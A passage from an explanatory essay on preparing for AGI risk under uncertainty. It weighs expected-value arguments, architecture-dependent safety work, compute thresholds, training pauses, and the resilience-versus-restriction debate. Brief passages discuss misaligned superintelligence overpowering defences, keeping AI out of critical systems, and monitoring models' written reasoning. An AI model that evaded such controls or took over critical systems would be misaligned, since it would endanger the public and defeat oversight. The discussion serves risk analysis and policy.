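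This argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats uncertainty about AGI as a reason to do nothing. It is weaker against someone who has reasons for a low estimate, because Byrnes relies on the claim that nobody should be 95% sure AGI is more than 30 years away. The heater is also an easy case, because moving it has no downside.

### Invented precision

A skeptic may object that all these probabilities are made up, and that a number such as 8.6% looks far more exact than the guesses behind it.

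In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. He accepts that such numbers are imprecise and that assigning probabilities to a long series of premises can introduce biases. He gives them anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" can hide the disagreement between someone who means 0.1% and someone who means 30%.

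A government that refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to fund the $10 billion programme. If it turns the programme down, it is acting as though p·r·L were below $10 billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this with the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The engineers who warned against launching in the cold had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

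People often do not need a precise estimate. If every reasonable value of p is between 0.1% and 20%, and the threshold is 1 in 114,000, then spending the $10 billion is justified whichever value is right. When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the uncertainty tends to favour preparing. Someone who gives even odds to a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million should act on the average, about 0.5%, which is well above the threshold.

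The objection has more force against r, the share of the danger that $10 billion would remove. Researchers can argue about p from surveys, past forecasts and the progress of AI, but they have much less evidence about r. The 1% figure is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. If r could be 0.001%, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.5% should want some reason to think r is higher before paying, at least if they count only American lives.

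### Arguing for 10% and acting on 90%

Some critics accept that a 10% risk of catastrophe would justify precautions but complain that people who make this argument do not act as if they believe the figure. According to these critics, campaigners claim in debate only that even a 10% risk is too high, then treat catastrophe as almost certain when they discuss politics, careers or charity. The critics argue that someone who believed the risk was 10% would expect hungry children, elections and art to matter for a long time.

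The difference matters in practice when a precaution does serious harm of its own. Suppose a 20-year halt to AI development would halve the risk, but would also delay medical advances from AGI that could have saved a billion people. At a 10% risk to 8 billion people, the halt saves 400 million lives on average, so it does more harm than good. At 90%, it saves 3.6 billion and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is 25%, so an argument that establishes only a 10% risk can't justify the halt.

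The critics' complaint often conflates people with different estimates, since some who worry about AI put the chance of danger at 10% and others at 90%. Someone who believes 90% can also honestly argue for "at least 10%" when that is enough to justify the policy under discussion, just as a doctor who is nearly sure of a diagnosis may tell a reluctant patient that even a small chance of it justifies a test. The argument becomes misleading when the person making it gets the listener to accept 10% and then asks for something that only 90% would justify.

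Even a campaigner who does this gives no evidence that the risk is low. A critic who shows that the risk is 10% rather than 90% has a good reason to oppose the halt, but the $10 billion programme would still cost only $1,250 per life saved.

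## Which preparations make sense when the route to general AI is unknown

The $10 billion programme saves lives that cheaply only if it removes 1% of the danger, and one of Chappell's commenters thinks such work would remove almost none of it. The commenter adds that most AI safety research goes into side issues because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. Governments also don't know what kind of technology to regulate, so the only law certain to cover it would be a ban on all AI research. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) states the premise bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*: "We have no idea how to create such machines."

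In a separate online exchange, another skeptic compared early safety work to studying a new kind of drug without being able to make or test it, and argued that one year of experiments would teach people more than a century of thinking. Someone who disagreed replied that if AGI came from a new architecture, many of the safety methods developed for LLMs might stop working, which would make the situation worse.

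Both sides expect a new architecture to make much of today's safety work useless. They reach opposite conclusions because one is judging whether the work is worth funding and the other how much danger there is. If the work won't apply to the new architecture, the danger is greater, but that isn't a reason to fund the work.

The reply is right that skeptics should be less reassured if safety methods don't carry over. If research cuts the risk from deep-learning AGI from 20% to 15% but leaves the risk from other architectures unchanged, and the other numbers stay as in the worked example, doubt about deep learning lowers the estimated total risk from 11.3% to 8.1%. That is a drop of 3.2 percentage points instead of 5.7.

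Early AI safety research has carried over unevenly to later systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like one. About 900 such judgements were enough. The robot's controller was a small neural network that did not process language, yet five years later OpenAI used an updated version of the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. By contrast, LLM developers use very little of the mathematics of ideal reasoners that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on for much of the 2010s.

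So the objection is too strong as a claim about all early work, but it does affect which work a skeptic should fund. Suppose $1 billion spent on methods for LLMs removes 1% of the danger from deep learning and 0.1% of the danger from other architectures, while $1 billion spent on more general theory removes 0.4% of both. Suppose also that, before doubting deep learning's route to general AI, the skeptic attributed 12 percentage points of risk to deep learning and 2 to other architectures. The LLM methods would then remove 0.122 points and the theory 0.056. If the doubt changes those risks to 2 and 6 points, the LLM methods would remove 0.026 points and the theory 0.032, so the theory becomes the better purchase, although both remove less risk than before.

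### What survives a change of architecture

Preparations differ in how much they depend on the route to AGI:

| Preparation | What would still be useful | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what a network is computing from its internal activity) | Tools for finding concepts, if the new system is also a neural network | Knowledge of particular LLMs |
| Training methods | Ways of using people's judgements to shape goals | Procedures that start from a model of human text |
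| Theory of goals and incentives | Most of it, if the new system pursues goals | Theories of how LLMs imitate people |
| Rules based on computing power | Most of them, if training still needs a large data centre | Nearly all of them, if a few chips are enough |
| Incident reporting and security | Most of it | Definitions and safeguards written for LLMs |
| Emergency powers | Legal authority and trained staff | Plans that rely on shutting down a few data centres |

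How a system gets its goals may matter more than whether it uses deep networks. Byrnes studies AIs that build a model of the world and learn from rewards which plans to choose. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he writes that such an AI could be a relative of today's LLMs, another kind of deep network or something closer to the brain, and that the difference hardly matters for safety. But he doubts that theories of how LLMs imitate characters would still be central even for some close relatives of LLMs. A skeptic who expects AGI to learn from rewards can fund research on reward-driven systems now, without knowing the architecture.

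Rules based on computing power are riskier, because an efficient enough method could fall below their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 used about twice that. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, and Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI is 500 times below the threshold. The rule could still work for a while if Greenblatt is right that the first version will be inefficient. For example, a method that needed 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation would exceed the threshold thirtyfold. Lowering the threshold to the level of the brain would extend the rule to anyone with about $200,000 to spend on a training run.

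Incident reporting doesn't need a threshold of this kind, because an AI breaking into a hospital's computers is an incident regardless of the AI's design. But legal definitions can still leave gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the hacking of Hugging Face to argue that the Act's reporting duty has serious limits. It also cites an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June as examples of the risk of underreporting.

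Security would have to change more. Companies now protect the huge files that hold a model's parameters. If the valuable secret were a simple learning method, as Byrnes expects, one employee could memorize it and take it elsewhere.

*Radical Optionality*, also from LawAI, argues that governments should build the ability to respond before they know what they will face. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, deep uncertainty about what it will be able to do, and an eventual need for government oversight. Doubt about deep learning weakens the first assumption but strengthens the second. Inspectors who understand several kinds of AI would be useful on more routes to general AI than a detailed rulebook for chatbots, though a government can easily hire such staff and then leave them idle.

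### Pausing large training runs

The route matters most for a proposed pause in training ever-larger models. Byrnes thinks a pause is probably good if AGI will come from LLMs, and may be good if it will come from closely related systems. For any other route, he thinks a pause would probably backfire. He argues that researchers who cannot scale up their models will put more effort into better algorithms, which would bring AGI sooner if it depends on a better algorithm.

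Suppose a pause would delay AGI from deep learning by five years but bring AGI from another architecture three years closer. The pause would then delay AGI on average only if deep learning had more than a 37.5% chance of being the route. In the worked example, deep learning accounted for six-sevenths of the chance of AGI by 2050 before the adjustment for skepticism, so the pause would delay AGI by nearly four years on average. After the adjustment, deep learning accounts for a quarter, and the pause would bring AGI a year closer on average. Under these assumptions, a skeptic about deep learning who fears AGI could have reason to oppose a pause.

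Byrnes calls the trade-off between scaling and algorithms a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it is that large. Testing algorithms also takes chips, and some of the most important past algorithmic improvements produced larger gains at larger scales. A pause might also scare off investors, leaving less money for every route.

LLMs now speed up the search for new methods, which was hardly true when Byrnes first made the argument in 2023. In the earlier example, coding and experiments made up half of 20 years' research, so agents that did them ten times faster would cut the wait to 11 years. If a pause froze the agents at three times faster, the wait would be about 13 years. This delay would work against the effect Byrnes fears, but nobody has measured either effect.

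Byrnes would rather slow algorithmic progress directly, by asking researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to AGI and asking managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He points out that SpaceX publishes far less than AI companies. He doesn't expect this to delay AGI by much, and it would be hard to enforce in AI because the people with the most important ideas may be the most eager to publish them.

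### Could safety work make things worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work itself may be dangerous. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but would not stop her falling, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises. AI is sure to fail at some point, with failure defined as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety work lets AI become more powerful before it first fails. And people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. The philosophers present the argument as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion, that people shouldn't do safety work, looks absurd.

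The third premise has some support. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots polite and useful enough to sell. Their success then helped pay for bigger models. A skeptic about LLMs would have a slightly different worry, that the same money paid for chips that a more dangerous architecture could use.

The first premise is harder to accept. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to achieve. Even if AI helped safety keep pace with danger, one brief lapse could be enough. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make one certain.

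A deeper problem with the comparison is that a fall ends the climb, but a disaster that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If development continued, withholding safety work would help only if the early disaster reduced the later danger by more than the safety work would have. The philosophers reply that their reasoning applies to every new climb. Yet they also call it naive to hope that even a severe failure would end all climbing. If they are right, a mild failure is unlikely to prevent a fatal one later.

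They make an exception for ordinary measures to limit damage, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to release, as long as the measures don't speed up AI. In their climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea because a falling climber could grab one. Antiviral drugs and good backup systems would help after many kinds of failure, and they add little to the power of the next AI. Their argument is stronger against research that mainly makes a model easier to sell.

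Delay has drawbacks too. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million preventable deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.19 percentage points. A skeptic who thinks LLMs will never become AGI should expect a pause on them to sacrifice smaller benefits, but also to prevent less danger.

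### Resilience or restriction

Restrictions can also concentrate power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They oppose "nonproliferation", measures that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to develop it or bans on models that anyone can download. If most products relied on a few models, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also leave only a few companies' employees with the access needed for safety research.

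Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Some of their measures would be useful however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They also want competition and openly available models, but admit that these might make a superintelligence harder to control.

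They give less weight to what they call speculative risks, where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements removed the worry. They count catastrophe from a misaligned AI as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war.

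The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the distinction makes no sense. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, some people wrongly dismissed the danger of Covid-19 because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread abroad. The AI Futures Project complains that such reasoning treats great uncertainty as safety.

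The asteroid example supports the reply better than it supports the original argument. Astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by gathering more evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend for AI. But if the estimate had stayed at 2% until it was almost too late to launch a spacecraft, no government could sensibly have treated it as zero. More research on AI may also leave the estimate of its risk unchanged.

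In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute, argues that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable bottleneck. Openly available models are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. If governments relied on restrictions and someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, they would lose that protection. Byrnes expects such a discovery, so anyone who shares his view of the technology has a strong reason not to rely on controlling chips.

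However, such a discovery could defeat resilience too. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary defences may work against weak AI, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Giving defenders powerful AI wouldn't help if that AI was also misaligned. Restriction works only if dangerous AI is expensive to build, and resilience works only if the AI is weak enough for people to survive its attacks. Neither would stop an AI that was cheap to build, arrived suddenly and was far cleverer than people. Skeptics who think such an AI is possible have to rely more on working out in advance how to give it safe goals, which Chappell's commenter considers impossible.

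Some people support the same policies for the opposite reason. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, because AI's danger makes it more important for the West not to slow down its defences.

### Measures that both sides accept

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "75% allies". Carlini later brought the two camps together and wrote the first draft of their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both camps say that alignment is unsolved even for current systems. They want more alignment research, and they want people to treat every AI as possibly misaligned, which means keeping AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.

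They also want independent auditors to test the most advanced systems during and after training, and they want developers to explain why they think a system is safe. They would strengthen protection for whistleblowers and build up technical expertise in government. Both camps think it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid progress in secret by automating its own research, although only one expects this to lead to superintelligence.

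The two camps agreed on these measures even though their forecasts were far apart. According to the joint essay, both thought in November 2025 that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. The "AI 2027" camp only barely held this view, with median dates ranging from 2030 to 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 more years. Despite the agreement on measures, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that there had still been no concrete federal action on several of them. They partly blame a US government that finds it easier to act against a few companies than to coordinate many agencies.

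A skeptic might change some details of these preparations. Much of the alignment research the two camps recommend concerns LLMs, including work on monitoring the reasoning that models write down. Someone who expects a different route should favour the research on how AIs generalise, meaning how training in one setting affects behaviour in another, because any system that learns will face that problem. The rules also need to cover more than today's leading companies, because auditors who visit OpenAI won't find out about a group of five researchers elsewhere with a promising method and a rack of chips. Protecting whistleblowers takes few resources and can extend the rules to such a group, but only if one of its members is worried enough to report it.

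Openness is a harder problem because both camps want information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly, while Byrnes wants the ideas behind AGI kept secret. A company could do both by publishing what its system can do and showing the learning method only to auditors. The auditors would then hold the most dangerous secrets of several competing companies, and would need better security than most AI developers have now.
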